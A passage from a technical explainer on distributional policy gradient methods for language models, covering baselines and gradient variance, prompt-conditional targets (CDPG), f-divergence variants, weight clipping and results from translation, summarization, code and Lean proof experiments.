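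If accepted and rejected texts have gradients of similar size, the baseline removes roughly 1/(1 + V) of the gradient noise, where V is the variance of the normalized weights. This is because it reduces the second moment of the weights from 1 + V to V. The same fraction is the effective sample size divided by the batch size, so in a batch of 100 samples with an effective sample size of one, the baseline removes about 1% of the noise. It therefore does little early on, when accepted texts are rare and better proposals matter most, and becomes valuable once the policy is close to the target.

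Near the target, a baseline helps more when the samples come from an old proposal. If the policy has reached the target but the samples still come from the base model, the variance without a baseline is 0.054, ten times the on-policy figure. The off-policy baseline again reduces it to zero.

### When a baseline adds noise

It would be natural to conclude that a baseline can only help. But Korbak and colleagues prove in an appendix that the average reward is not the best constant to subtract in reinforcement learning, and the same argument applies to DPG at any fixed θ. The constant that minimizes the variance is

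B* = average of (weight × squared gradient size) / average of (squared gradient size)

with both averages under the policy. This equals the plain average only if the weight is uncorrelated with the size of the gradient. The variance is a parabola in the constant with its lowest point at B*, so subtracting Z reduces the noise if Z is less than twice B* and increases it if Z is more than twice B*.

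For the base model in the table, B* is 0.93, far above Z = 0.10, and using it would cut the variance from 0.160 to 0.0004. This gain is mostly specific to this example, where all the rejected probability is on AA. The policy produces AA so often that its gradient is tiny, so a large baseline adds hardly any noise there. If the same 90% were spread evenly over 900 rejected sequences, which is more like real text, B* would be about 0.09 and Z would be close to optimal.

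With real text, the average reward may still be far from the best baseline. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that longer responses have larger gradients and that length tends to be correlated with reward. They also show that the variance grows without limit as the baseline moves away from the optimum.

The off-policy baseline has a weakness of its own, because it divides the policy's probability by the proposal's. Here is a constructed illustration with two outcomes, one logit and Z = 1:

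| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal q | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Target p | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Policy π_θ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight without baseline | 0.99 | 2 |
| Weight with baseline | 0.48 | −48 |

The baseline raises the variance of the gradient roughly 250-fold, from about 0.02 to about 5.6. The policy has moved its probability to an outcome that the proposal produces once in a hundred draws. The average update is the same with or without the baseline, but with it, about half of that update comes from this rare outcome.

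The policy in this illustration fits the target much worse than the proposal does, with a forward KL of 0.60 against 0.004. Such a gap should be rare in a normal run of KL-adaptive DPG, which starts with the policy and proposal equal and copies the policy to the proposal whenever the policy improves. But if a bad update caused one, the algorithm would keep the old proposal, and the updates would stay noisy until the policy recovered.

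On-policy sampling avoids the division by q, but the baseline can still increase the variance. Suppose the target puts all its probability on one outcome, which the policy already produces 90% of the time. With one logit and Z = 1, subtracting Z raises the variance from 0.001 to 0.071, because samples of the other outcome are rare and have large gradients, and the baseline changes their weight from 0 to −1. As with AA, the effect depends on a single outcome dominating the samples, so it is more likely on a task with one short answer than on open-ended text.

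Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, derive the best off-policy constant for ordinary reinforcement learning. If R is the reward, w is the ratio π_θ(x)/q(x) and g is the gradient of log π_θ(x), then

b* = Σ w²‖g‖²R / Σ w²‖g‖²

where the sums run over the batch. Putting P(x)/π_θ(x) in place of R gives the corresponding constant for DPG. In the two-outcome illustration it is about 0.06, compared with Z = 1, and subtracting 0.06·π_θ(x)/q(x) removes all the noise. (With two outcomes and one logit, some constant always can.)

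The formula requires the gradient size of every sample, which could mean computing all the gradients twice. Huang and colleagues avoid this by keeping running totals of w·R·g and w·g, then subtracting b* times the second total from the first at the end. On a long mathematics task with tool use, their system matched the accuracy of ordinary on-policy training in about 42 hours instead of 105. Most of that speedup comes from generating text while training continues. The system also lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, so the result does not show how much the baseline contributed. No comparable experiment seems to exist for DPG.

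### What GDC++ gained

Korbak and colleagues compared GDC with GDC++ on ten tasks, using 40-token texts and the same small GPT-2 as Khalifa and colleagues. Six tasks had filter targets, two based on a single word, two on a list of topic words and two on a sentiment classifier. The other four used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on biographies and set desired percentages for women, for topics or for both. Each run took about five days on two GPUs.

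| Filter | Forward KL before training | Forward KL, GDC | Forward KL, GDC++ | Pass rate, GDC | Pass rate, GDC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | 6.02 | 2.57 | 2.10 | 65% | 69% |
| "WikiLeaks" | 8.54 | 3.22 | 2.21 | 75% | 77% |
| Science words | 2.79 | 2.27 | 1.78 | 52% | 54% |
| Politics words | 2.65 | 2.70 | 2.01 | 58% | 49% |
| Positive sentiment | 2.06 | 1.68 | 1.67 | 59% | 60% |
| Negative sentiment | 2.14 | 1.72 | 1.66 | 52% | 51% |

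The baseline lowered the forward KL on all six tasks, though only very slightly on the sentiment tasks. It helped the pass rate much less. On the politics task, GDC++ passed the filter less often than GDC but was still closer to the target. Subtracting −log(pass rate) from each forward KL, as in Kim and colleagues' formula, leaves a divergence of 2.70 − 0.54 = 2.16 for GDC's accepted texts and 2.01 − 0.71 = 1.30 for those of GDC++. GDC produced political texts more often, but they were less like the original model's political texts. GDC's total forward KL ended slightly higher than before training.

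The results for biographies are harder to interpret. Korbak and colleagues report in a caption that GDC++ had a lower forward KL than GDC on all ten tasks, but their figures show this for only nine. The exception is the task that combines sports with gender balance, where GDC reached 0.24 and GDC++ 0.87. I would not rely much on either number.

The same results list a forward KL of 0.00 for the untrained model on the other combined task, which is impossible because the target excludes most of that model's output.

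Korbak and colleagues tested whether less noise allows smaller batches by repeating two tasks with batches of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 samples. One task was the "amazing" filter, and the other required four topics in equal shares. GDC++ did better than GDC at every batch size, especially with small batches. On the "amazing" task, GDC++ reached a 50% pass rate after 1 million samples with batches of 256, and after 4 million with batches of 2,048. GDC with batches of 256 never reached 50%.

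GDC++ needed about 3,900 updates with the small batches and 1,950 with the large ones. The small batches were an eighth of the size but needed only twice as many updates, which explains the fourfold saving in samples.

GDC's failure to reach 50% may be weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's standard run length is 4,500 updates, or about 1.15 million samples with batches of 256. If that length applied here, GDC's run stopped soon after the point at which GDC++ reached 50%, and GDC might have reached it in a longer run. Korbak and colleagues also report no error bars for their main results because, they say, different random seeds made a negligible difference.

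In direct measurements with three seeds per task, the baseline lowered the variance of both the gradient and the weights on the "amazing" task and on the task of balancing women and men in biographies. Together with the batch-size experiment, this is good evidence that the baseline helps when the proposal stays close to the policy, as it does in KL-adaptive DPG. These experiments provide little evidence about whether it helps when the policy has moved far from the proposal.

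### Leaving one sample out

Subtracting Z relies on the average weight being Z, which is a special property of forward KL. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) extended DPG to other divergences in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. For these divergences, the average pseudo-reward generally changes as the policy learns, so the baseline is an estimate of that average.

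Kruszewski and colleagues estimate it from the other responses to the same prompt. Their system generates G = 4 responses per prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average pseudo-reward R of the other three:

b_i = (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} R_j

Leaving response i out of its own baseline b_i keeps the gradient unbiased. The four responses are drawn independently, so b_i acts as a constant with respect to response i, and the earlier proof applies.

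Including all four responses in the average would break this independence, and Kruszewski and colleagues note that it biases the estimate. Han and Hu show that the bias only scales down the gradient. For a group of G responses, subtracting the whole group's average gives exactly the leave-one-out gradient multiplied by (G − 1)/G, or three quarters for a group of four. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this.

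For plain forward KL with normalized weights p(x)/π_θ(x), the average is 1, so Kruszewski and colleagues could simply subtract 1, which is the GDC++ baseline on a different scale. But they also use other divergences and cap large pseudo-rewards, and both change the average. A long running average would be impractical in any case, because their training set has 10,000 problems and each comes up only about three times. (Estimating Z separately for each prompt is a problem in itself.)

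With groups of four samples, the leave-one-out baseline is itself noisy because it averages only three of them. In the four-sequence example, when the samples come from the base model, Han and Hu's formulas give the averaged gradient a variance of 0.040 without a baseline, 0.032 with the exact Z and 0.034 with the leave-one-out average. When the model matches the target, all the weights are equal, so the leave-one-out baseline removes the noise completely, as Z does.

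The two baselines also weight failures differently. If only one response in a group of four passes, with weight 1, subtracting the leave-one-out baseline leaves its weight at 1 and gives each failure a weight of −1/3. If all four fail, which happens in 66% of groups from the base model, every weight and every leave-one-out baseline is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the gradient. Subtracting Z instead would give each failure a weight of −0.10.

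*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some evidence that ignoring such groups is reasonable. Its method averages ∇log π_θ over the K correct responses among N. The usual proof for baselines does not apply, because the average divides by K, which depends on every sample. The method instead subtracts the average of ∇log π_θ over all N responses, which is zero in expectation. Each correct response then has weight 1/K − 1/N, and each failure has weight −1/N. The subtraction generally lowered the measured variance, especially with few responses per prompt. When no response was correct, skipping the prompt worked better than lowering the probability of every response, even though skipping slightly changes the expected gradient.

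## Targets that depend on a prompt

A translation model needs a different target for each source sentence, because the input determines which outputs are acceptable and how likely each one is. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) extends DPG to this case with Conditional DPG (CDPG), which trains a single policy to match a family of targets, one per prompt.

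### One policy, many targets

For a prompt c, the base model gives a response x the probability a(x|c), and a filter b(x,c) checks the response against the prompt. The target has the same form as before:

P_c(x) = a(x|c)b(x,c), and p_c(x) = P_c(x)/Z_c

Z_c is the share of the base model's responses to c that pass. The loss is the cross-entropy between p_c and the policy, averaged over prompts. Its gradient is minus the average, over prompts and over the policy's own responses, of

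[P_c(x) / (Z_c · π_θ(x|c))] · ∇log π_θ(x|c)

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw N prompts from the training set.
2. Draw M responses to each prompt from the current policy, and compute the weight w = P_c(x)/π_θ(x|c) of each response.
3. Average the M weights for each prompt to get an estimate Ẑ_c of Z_c.
4. Shuffle the N × M responses and update the policy, multiplying each response's gradient by w/(Ẑ_c + ε).

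The small constant ε prevents division by zero when none of a prompt's responses pass.

### Why the learning rate cannot absorb Z_c

With a single target, the learning rate absorbs the constant factor 1/Z. With many targets, omitting 1/Z_c multiplies each prompt's gradient by that prompt's own Z_c, so a prompt with Z_c = 0.5 gets 100 times the weight of one with Z_c = 0.005. This weighting is backwards because it favors the prompt where the base model is already closer to its target. The base model's forward KL is −log Z_c, which is 0.69 for the first prompt and 5.3 for the second.

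Omitting Z_c doesn't change the target for any single prompt. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026), which studies weighted training on base-model samples, proves that the correct weights are unique up to a factor that depends only on the prompt. A policy flexible enough to match every p_c would therefore have the same optimum with or without Z_c. But training stops after a limited number of steps, and some policies can't match every target. In both cases, omitting Z_c favours the easy prompts.

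The damage depends on how much Z_c varies. Let V be the variance of Z_c across prompts divided by its squared mean. If each prompt is weighted in proportion to Z_c, then N prompts have about as much influence as N/(1 + V) equally weighted ones. For example, if the standard deviation is twice the mean, then V = 4 and 32 prompts count as about six.

### Dividing by an estimate from the same samples

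CDPG estimates Z_c from the responses that it then trains on, which introduces a bias. The extreme case is M = 1. The estimate Ẑ_c is then just the weight of the only response, so if ε is negligible, an accepted response gets w/w = 1, whatever w was. A rejected response gets 0. The average update is

Σ π_θ(x|c) b(x,c) ∇log π_θ(x|c) = ∇ Σ π_θ(x|c) b(x,c)

This is the gradient of the policy's pass rate, so the algorithm has become REINFORCE with the filter as reward. The base model's probability a(x|c) has cancelled, and nothing pulls the policy back toward the original proportions. Distribution matching has turned into reward maximization. (With a reward target a(x|c)exp(r/β), every response would get weight 1, and the average update would be zero.)

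This problem shrinks gradually as M grows. The nearly collapsed policy from the four-sequence example outputs AB 98% of the time and BA and BB 1% each. The table shows the mixture that the average update trains this policy to imitate.

| Responses per prompt | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| M = 4 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| M = 32 | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Exact Z_c | 60% | 30% | 10% |

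Even with 32 responses, the update only partly corrects the collapse. About 52% of such groups contain only AB. With the exact Z_c, each AB would have a normalized weight of 0.61, and the rare groups containing BA would have a much larger total weight. Dividing by the group's own average instead gives every group the same total weight, so the groups with only AB get too much.

At the first update, the policy still equals the base model, so all accepted responses have equal weight. The update averages ∇log π_θ over them, and it is zero if there are none. The bias doesn't change the direction of the expected update, but it multiplies its length by the probability that at least one of the M responses passes, 1 − (1 − Z_c)^M.

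| Responses per prompt | Factor for Z_c = 0.5 | Factor for Z_c = 0.005 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.020 | 47 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 2.1 |

With one response per prompt, the easy prompt still counts 100 times as much as the hard one, even after we divide by the estimate.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses the same estimator throughout training and identifies the objective that the estimator follows exactly. Let pass@k be the probability that at least one of k responses passes. *RL2ML* (2026) expands the logarithm of the pass rate, up to a constant, into the infinite series pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + .... With M responses, the estimator follows the first M terms, so one response gives the plain pass rate and more responses bring the objective closer to the logarithm.

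After the first update, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* still weights all correct responses equally, whereas CDPG weights them by a(x|c)/π_θ(x|c), which lowers the weight of responses the policy has started to overproduce.

### Hard prompts drop out

If each response to a prompt passes with probability Z_c = 0.006 and we sample M = 32 responses, the probability that none passes is 0.994³², or about 82%. In a round with 32 such prompts, the model learns from only five or six on average. A 90% chance of at least one accepted response would require 383 responses per prompt.

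*SERA* (2026) addresses the same problem for *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. It samples more responses for prompts with low success rates and fewer for the rest, keeping the total fixed. CDPG could do the same, since its targets don't depend on how many responses each prompt gets.

The policy can still improve on a prompt that contributes nothing to training, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. If it learns to write digits in a few translations, it will probably write more of them in others. This transfer is plausible when the filter requires the same simple change for every prompt, but less so when every prompt is a different mathematical problem.

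### Translation, summaries and code

Korbak and colleagues tested CDPG on four filters. Each run trained on 5,000 prompts for 1,000 rounds with N = 32, so each prompt was used about six times. They used another 5,000 prompts for testing.

| Task | Model | What a response must do to pass | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | T5-small | Write number words such as "two" as digits | 32 |
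| News summaries | T5-small | Name at least four entities, all of them in the article | 32 |
| Python functions | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | Compile | 64 |
| Python functions | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | Follow the PEP 8 style guide without any violation | 64 |

The translation filter was the strictest. T5 normally translates "two" as "deux" rather than a digit, and only 0.6% of its translations passed before training. CDPG raised this to about 70%, with almost no drop in BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. Some drop was unavoidable because the human translations rarely use digits either. REINFORCE also learned to pass the filter, but did so by filling its translations with long strings of digits, and its BLEU score fell sharply. Adding a KL penalty to REINFORCE kept the model close to the original, but it did not learn the task.

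One test sentence describes Turkey's position as "a particularly thorny question, and one that has been cause for most debate". The word "one" makes the filter require a "1" in the translation, although no good French translation would contain it. The CDPG model translated the sentence normally and failed, while the REINFORCE model output a string of digits and passed. The pass rate slightly understates the quality of the CDPG model's translations.

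Korbak and colleagues also report that CDPG cut the average forward KL nearly in half on this task. This figure is less reliable because they estimate the divergence from groups of responses, as they do Z_c. An estimate from M responses can't exceed log M, which is 3.5 for M = 32, but the true average at the start was at least −log 0.006, or 5.1. If the evaluation used groups as small as those in training, it underestimated the starting divergence.

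On summarization, CDPG was the only method that steadily reduced the estimated forward KL. Its summaries named more people, places and organizations, and a larger share of these appeared in the article. The summaries also overlapped more with the human-written ones, which were not used in training. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the original model's summaries included too few correct names. REINFORCE also added many names, but they were often irrelevant or invented.

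For code, CDPG raised the share of functions that compile from about 40% to 65%. This tests only syntax, since Python doesn't run a function's body when defining it. Training with the style filter reduced the average number of style violations from about four per function, and also made more functions compile. CDPG kept the functions at roughly their original length and complexity. REINFORCE produced shorter functions, which have less room for errors, and the KL-penalized method produced repetitive ones.

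One comparison isolates the effect of Z_c by replacing the per-prompt estimates with a single running average for all prompts. This version did much worse than CDPG on translation. On summaries it was worse on every measure, and its forward KL began to rise again after about 500 rounds. The gap was much smaller on code, especially for the compilation filter.

Korbak and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in Z_c, which they measured for summaries and code. Z_c varied more relative to its mean across articles than across function signatures, so a shared constant was a worse approximation for summaries. This is what we would expect from the reweighting argument. However, they compared only three filters, and the two code filters share a model and a dataset, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

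### Four responses per prompt

Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z_c from even fewer samples. In their work on Lean proofs, each update uses 128 problems with four responses each, and they estimate each problem's Z_c from the same four responses. Instead of using ε, they set a minimum of 10⁻⁴ for the estimate.

The floor matters even when some responses pass. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and the policy has learned to solve it regularly. The weights of the correct proofs are then tiny, and dividing them by a floor of 10⁻⁴ instead of by 10⁻⁶ makes the problem count a hundredth as much as it should.

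In an appendix, Kruszewski and colleagues compare the online estimate with estimates computed before training from 128 base-model responses per problem. These precomputed estimates stay valid throughout training and are independent of the training responses. Errors in them therefore make the gradient steps for a prompt too large or too small but do not, on average, bias those steps toward responses the policy already favors. The better estimates brought no clear advantage, and they required about 1.25 million extra responses, twelve times as many as the training run used, so the online estimate was the sensible choice.

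The result may not carry over to stricter filters. The base model already succeeded in about 55% of its attempts at the held-out problems. At that rate, 96% of groups of four responses contain a correct proof, compared with 2% at the translation task's rate. Four responses may have been enough for most of these problems. An improvement that needs less compute would be to pool the estimates whenever a problem recurs, as KL-adaptive DPG does for its single Z.

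### Targets defined on the sampled group

Several papers from 2026 avoid Z_c altogether by defining the target only on the responses in hand. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, draw K responses to a prompt from the current policy and give response k the target probability

w_k = exp(R_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(R_j/τ)

where R is the reward and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the target favours high rewards. The sum has only K terms, so it is exact and trivial to compute. They then compare this target with the policy's own distribution over the group, which starts at 1/K for each response and shifts as the policy changes. Minimizing forward KL multiplies each response's gradient by w_k minus the policy's current share. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a very similar target, with rewards standardized within each group.

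CDPG also uses a group of responses, but it uses them to estimate a target that is independent of the group and, unlike the group target, includes the base model. Suppose the nearly collapsed policy produces AB, AB, AB and BA. All four pass, so their rewards are equal, the group target is 1/4 for each, and the policy doesn't change. CDPG gives BA 94% of the group's weight, because the base model produced BA half as often as AB and the policy now almost never produces it.

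The two approaches still agree in an ideal case. Qu and colleagues show that if the policy could match its target exactly over all possible responses, after t rounds it would be proportional to π₀(x)exp(tR(x)/τ), where π₀ is the starting model. With a pass-or-fail reward, the probability of failing responses goes to zero as t grows and the accepted responses keep their original proportions, so the policy converges to the CDPG target. But each round starts from the current policy, so imperfect training and graded rewards cause the same drift as in repeated filtered fine-tuning.

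Qu and colleagues compared their method with three standard group-based algorithms on five combinations of models and tasks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. The forward-KL version had higher average accuracy than the corresponding standard algorithm in 13 of 15 comparisons and higher pass@k in all 15. It also had higher pass@k than their reverse-KL version in 13 of 15. These results are good evidence that the choice of divergence affects diversity. The method isn't designed to keep models close to the base model's distribution, and the results don't show that it does.

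One of their ablations applies only partly to CDPG. They removed the policy's share from the multiplier, leaving each response weighted by w_k alone, and performance dropped severely. CDPG's normalized weights have the same form, but the group target leaves failures some probability. With one success among four responses and τ equal to the standard deviation of the rewards, the three failures together still have 23%, so the ablated method partly imitates wrong answers. CDPG with a filter gives failures zero probability. The benefit of subtracting a baseline does carry over to CDPG.

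### Does forward KL require samples from the target?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also build a target on each group. They justify this by stating that forward KL is intractable because it requires samples from the full target. This is wrong in general, because importance weighting lets us use samples from other distributions. CDPG samples from the policy, as do Kruszewski and colleagues in their forward-KL run, where they cap large weights. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* samples from the base model. None of these methods needs to sum over all possible responses.

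Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the problem of finding the shortest route through 20 cities, which has about 10¹⁸ possible tours. The number of samples needed depends on how far the proposal is from the target, rather than on the number of tours itself. For example, a filter that accepts every tour shorter than the median accepts half of all random tours, however many there are. But forward KL does become impractical when good responses are extremely rare.

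Li and colleagues' method is also further from forward KL than the description suggests. It minimizes the squared difference between the two group distributions, because they expect the forward-KL gradient to explode when the policy gives a response very little probability. This needn't happen, because the gradient in Qu and colleagues' formula depends on a difference between two probabilities, which is never larger than 1. Li and colleagues also compute the policy's distribution from the average log-probability per token. If all responses have length L, a perfect match makes the policy proportional to exp(L·r/α), where r is the reward and α the temperature, not to exp(r/α) as they state.

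The missing base model would be a more serious problem if the target were applied to all possible texts, because nearly all of its probability would then be on gibberish. The reward is at most 1.1 and α is around 1, so a perfect answer gets only about three times the weight of a random token sequence, and random sequences vastly outnumber answers. The method works because the groups come from a pretrained model, which rarely writes gibberish.

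Li and colleagues add their matching loss to GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rewards responses for doing better than others to the same prompt. On a set of visual optimization problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with both reached 43.1% of the quality of a conventional solver's answers, compared with 38.4% for GRPO alone. Training with only the matching loss gave 38.5%, so the gain came from combining the two.

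Restricting the target to a group doesn't help with rare successes either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover the best solutions when a group contains no valid one. They selected training problems that the base models solved 5% to 80% of the time, a range that would exclude a typical sentence from the translation task.

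## Clipped weights and intermediate divergences

Better proposals and baselines reduce the noise in the forward-KL gradient without changing the objective. A more direct remedy is to limit the weight of any single text. This changes the divergence that training minimizes, and therefore which mistakes the policy makes when it doesn't fully match the target.

### One gradient for many divergences

Go and colleagues showed that DPG works for a whole family of measures called f-divergences. Each one comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, which turns the ratio of policy to target into a penalty:

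D_f(π_θ‖p) = Σ p(x) · f(π_θ(x)/p(x))

(If p(x) = 0, the term is π_θ(x) times the slope of f at very large ratios.) The factor p(x) cancels in the gradient:

∇D_f = Σ f′(π_θ(x)/p(x)) · ∇π_θ(x) = Σ π_θ(x) · f′(π_θ(x)/p(x)) · ∇log π_θ(x)

This is an average under the policy, so samples from the policy can estimate it. A downhill step multiplies ∇log π_θ(x) by the pseudo-reward −f′(π_θ(x)/p(x)). Go and colleagues call the method f-DPG. With w for the normalized weight p(x)/π_θ(x), the main cases are:

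- Forward KL: f(t) = −log t has slope −1/t, so the pseudo-reward is w. This is the original DPG.
- Reverse KL: f(t) = t log t has slope log t + 1, so the pseudo-reward is log w − 1. For a reward target, log w = r(x)/β − log(π_θ(x)/a(x)) − log Z. The constants cancel on average, just as a baseline does, and the rest is the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, divided by β.
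- Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the policy and the target each are from their 50–50 mixture: f(t) = t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) has slope log(2t/(t+1)), so the pseudo-reward is log(1 + w) − log 2.

Go and colleagues also tried total variation distance, whose pseudo-reward is 0.5 if the policy gives a text less probability than the target does and −0.5 if it gives more. The table compares all four pseudo-rewards, each shifted to be zero when the two probabilities are equal.

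| w = p(x)/π_θ(x) | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.69 | −∞ | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.68 | −4.6 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 0.5 |

The bottom row is the earlier case in which the policy produces BB once in 10,000 draws instead of once in ten. A single BB can overwhelm the rest of the batch under forward KL, while under Jensen–Shannon it counts for about as much as a few ordinary texts. But the average pull toward BB is also weaker under Jensen–Shannon, at 0.0001 × 6.2 ≈ 0.0006 compared with 0.0001 × 999 ≈ 0.1 under forward KL. With either divergence, the policy still has to produce BB before it can learn from it.

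Reverse KL, at the top of the table, has the opposite problem. Its pseudo-reward has no lower bound, so texts with very low probability under the target dominate the update.

### The experiments of 2023

Go and colleagues compared the four divergences mostly on the small GPT-2. They sampled from the current policy throughout, the setting where forward-KL weights have no upper bound.

One target multiplied the base model's probability by the tenth power of a classifier's score for positive sentiment. Training with reverse KL gave the most positive text and by far the lowest reverse KL, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and the text was less varied. Training with any of those three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

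The next targets were filters for a single word, ranging from "amazing", which appears in about one text in 1,000, to "Wikileaks", which appears in eight in a million. Reverse KL is infinite for these targets. Forward KL performed worst among the remaining methods, even when performance was measured by forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that the variance of its pseudo-rewards is the cause.

They tested this explanation by using another model of the same architecture as the target, so that the policy could match it exactly. Forward KL still lagged, and its pseudo-rewards still varied widely. Larger batches reduced its variance but did not eliminate the lag. Reverse KL lost diversity early in training but then recovered it. These results suggest that noise was the main problem with forward KL, and that the lasting loss of diversity under reverse KL occurred because the policies could not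 match their targets.

Total variation also had a weakness when the base model was already fairly close to the target. Its pseudo-reward jumps between −0.5 and 0.5 and never shrinks as the policy improves, so it is noisy there. One such task aimed to raise a classifier's rating of how respectfully GPT-2 continued prompts about Muslims from 0.385 to 0.568, the rating for Christians. On average, training raised the rating for Muslims from 68% to 80% of the rating for Christians.

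Jensen–Shannon was a good compromise between alignment and diversity in every experiment. The ranking of the divergences on the sentiment task stayed the same as the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. However, these are small models, and the forward-KL runs had no cap on their weights.

### From forward KL to REINFORCE

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of f-divergences with an adjustable setting, α. Their method, α-DPG, has the pseudo-reward

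[(p(x)/π_θ(x))^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)

At α = 0 this is w − 1, which is forward KL with its usual baseline. As α approaches 1 it approaches log w, which is reverse KL. In training they drop the constant 1/(1 − α), cap the result, and subtract a leave-one-out baseline:

min((p(x)/π_θ(x))^(1−α) − 1, M), with M = 10

Without the cap, the average pull toward an accepted text is π_θ · (p/π_θ)^(1−α) = π_θ^α · p^(1−α). This is a weighted geometric mean of the forward-KL pull, p(x), and the REINFORCE pull, π_θ(x). The table shows the resulting mixture that the average update trains the nearly collapsed policy to imitate. That policy outputs AB 98% of the time and BA and BB 1% each.

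| α | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 78.6% | 14.9% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 89.9% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For any α below 1, a flexible enough policy still ends at the target, because the mixture equals the policy only when the policy equals p. But the correction becomes very weak as α approaches 1. At α = 0.999, a weight of 1,000 becomes 1.007 and a weight of 0.001 becomes 0.993. With a filter target, all accepted texts therefore count almost equally, and rejected texts count as zero. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that this is REINFORCE with the filter as reward. The method then maximizes reward rather than minimizing the reverse KL, which is infinite for a filter target.

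### What clipping costs

Kruszewski and colleagues report that without the cap, training is unstable for small α, such as 0.5 or below. The cap takes effect when w^(1−α) exceeds 11. At the start of training the policy is the base model, so every accepted response has w = 1/Z_c. At α = 0 the cap therefore affects prompts with Z_c below 1/11, about 0.09. The threshold falls to 11^(−4/3), about 0.041, at α = 0.25 and to about 0.008 at α = 0.5. The table shows the total average pull toward a prompt's accepted responses at the first update, if Z_c is known exactly.

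| Z_c | α = 0, no cap | α = 0, cap | α = 0.25, no cap | α = 0.25, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.18 | 0.011 |

Below the threshold, a prompt's influence is proportional to Z_c, as it would be if the algorithm didn't divide by Z_c. This reduces influence most for the hardest prompts, where a diverse model would be most useful.

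The cap doesn't change the target, though. The capped pseudo-reward still never decreases as w grows, so it is the exact pseudo-reward of another f-divergence, which is also zero only when the policy matches p. The cap does reduce the penalty for missing outputs that p includes. A policy that outputs AB two-thirds of the time and BA one-third has an infinite forward KL because it never outputs BB, but its divergence under the capped version at α = 0 is about 0.25.

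Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z_c as the average unnormalized weight of the four responses they train on. None of the four weights can be more than four times their average, so w is at most 4, the pseudo-reward is at most 3, and a cap of 10 never takes effect. It is therefore unclear how often the cap acted in the published experiments. The reported instability may come from runs with a precomputed Z_c, where the thresholds above apply, or the code may differ from the description.

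If the description is right, the four-response estimate limits the weights more tightly than the cap does, and the run labelled α = 0 differs noticeably from true forward KL. For the nearly collapsed policy, estimating Z_c from four responses trains the policy toward 93% AB. With an exact Z_c, even α = 0.5 would train it toward 90% AB.

### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. They used 10,000 problems known to be solvable and held out 200 of them for testing. Each run had 200 steps, with 512 proofs per step and at most 1,024 tokens per proof. They sampled 256 proofs per test problem. Pass@1 is the average success rate, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof.

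The experiments compared α-DPG with several reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO without a KL penalty. RLOO is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, and ReMax is REINFORCE with the reward of the model's most likely answer as the baseline. Pass@k training rewards the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
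| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| ReMax | 69.6% | 84.5% |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

As α increases from 0 to 0.999, success on a single attempt rises by ten points and coverage falls by 6.5 points. At α = 0.999 the results are close to those of GRPO and RLOO, as expected from the theory, because the updates are nearly the same. The proofs also became less varied. The entropy of the lemmas they used was 4.1 for the base model, 3.9 at α = 0.25 and 2.5 at α = 0.999. On one problem, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

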